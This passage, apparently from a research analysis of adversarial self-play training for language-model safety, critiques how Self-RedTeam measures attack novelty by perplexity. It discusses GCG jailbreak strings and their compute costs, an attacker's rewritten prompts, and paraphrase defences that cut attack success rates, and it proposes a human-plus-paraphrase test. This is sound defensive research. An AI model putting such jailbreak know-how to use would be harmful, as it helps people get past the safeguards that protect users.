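Misspelled requests and requests in uncommon languages may also fall into this gap. People send such requests every day, so the argument for training on attacks that users might send applies to them, even though a reference model assigns them low probability. A designer could add harmful and harmless prompts of both kinds to the defender's training without changing the attacker's penalty.

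Adding optimised strings would take more compute. Alon and Kamfonas needed 50 hours on one A100 GPU to attack 67 requests with GCG, or about 45 minutes per request. At that rate, attacking all 26,000 of Self-RedTeam's seeds would take about 19,000 hours, and attacking 300 would take about 220. A few hundred examples might be enough to improve resistance, but none of the co-training papers tested this.

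### What Self-RedTeam's perplexity measures

Liu and colleagues treat the rise in perplexity, from 8.62 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender to 24.74 in self-play, as evidence that self-play discovers new attacks. However, their appendix gives 8.62 as the figure for the untrained base model. If the appendix is right, the comparison shows that training changed the attacks, but not that a learning defender caused the change.

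The perplexity of 24.74 also comes from the version with supervised data, and self-play alone reached 20.00. That data contains answers to harmless prompts, so it is unlikely to have supplied new attack strategies. Adding it raised perplexity but slightly lowered the variety of the attacks' meanings, from 0.866 to 0.863.

If 8.62 does belong to the untrained model, it is an unusually low baseline, because a model predicts its own writing well. The human-written prompts in Hardy and colleagues' tests had a typical perplexity of 72 or more under a similar model. So 25 is well within the range of ordinary text, and the rise from 8.62 could come from a change of style.

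If Liu and colleagues averaged the perplexities of individual attacks, a minority of strange prompts could also account for the rise. The average would rise by the same amount if nine attacks in ten stayed at 8.62 and the tenth had a perplexity of 170. One published rewrite shows how hard it is to tell novelty from nonsense. The attacker turned a seed question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about which cryptic prophecy had triggered Cambodia's civil war. The new question is surprising and grammatical but no longer makes much sense.

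A prompt can have low perplexity and still be meaningless. Some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts ended in 20 exclamation marks, left over from the start of the GCG search, and had perplexities below 18 because repetition is easy to predict.

Liu and colleagues' classification of tactics is better evidence of novelty. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 in self-play, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. But GPT-4o, which classified the attacks, had to assign a tactic to every attack, even one that made no sense, so the attacks could still include gibberish.

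### A test for useful novelty

The most informative test would combine human readers with paraphrasing. People who see only the attack would say what it asks for, and researchers would compare their answers with the original seed. A separate model would then reword the attack, and a judge not used in training would classify whether the new version still drew a harmful answer.

| Readers understand the request | Reworded attack still works | Likely explanation |
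|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The attack works through its meaning |
| Yes | No | The attack depends on exact wording |
| No | Yes | The rewording model found a meaning that readers missed |
| No | No | The attack is gibberish that exploits the defender |

The Gemini results show why the test needs both parts. Rewording cut the success rate of unreadable attacks on the smaller Gemini 1.5 model from 84.4% to zero, but it cut that of one kind of fluent attack from 97.6% to 1%. Another kind still worked 40% of the time. A reworded attack can therefore fail even if people could understand the original. The rewording model may also refuse the task or remove the disguise, so researchers should count refusals separately and check that each new version keeps the request and the tactic.

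An attack that passes both parts is meaningful but may not be new. To check, the researchers could sample several thousand attacks from the untrained attacker and count how often the same tactic appears. They could then train separate copies of one defender on equal numbers of familiar attacks, new meaningful attacks and gibberish, and test each copy on DAN, GCG and ordinary requests. If the new meaningful attacks improved resistance to DAN more than the familiar ones did, the novelty would be useful. If the gibberish improved resistance to GCG without causing more refusals of ordinary requests, a penalty that removes all gibberish would discard useful training data.
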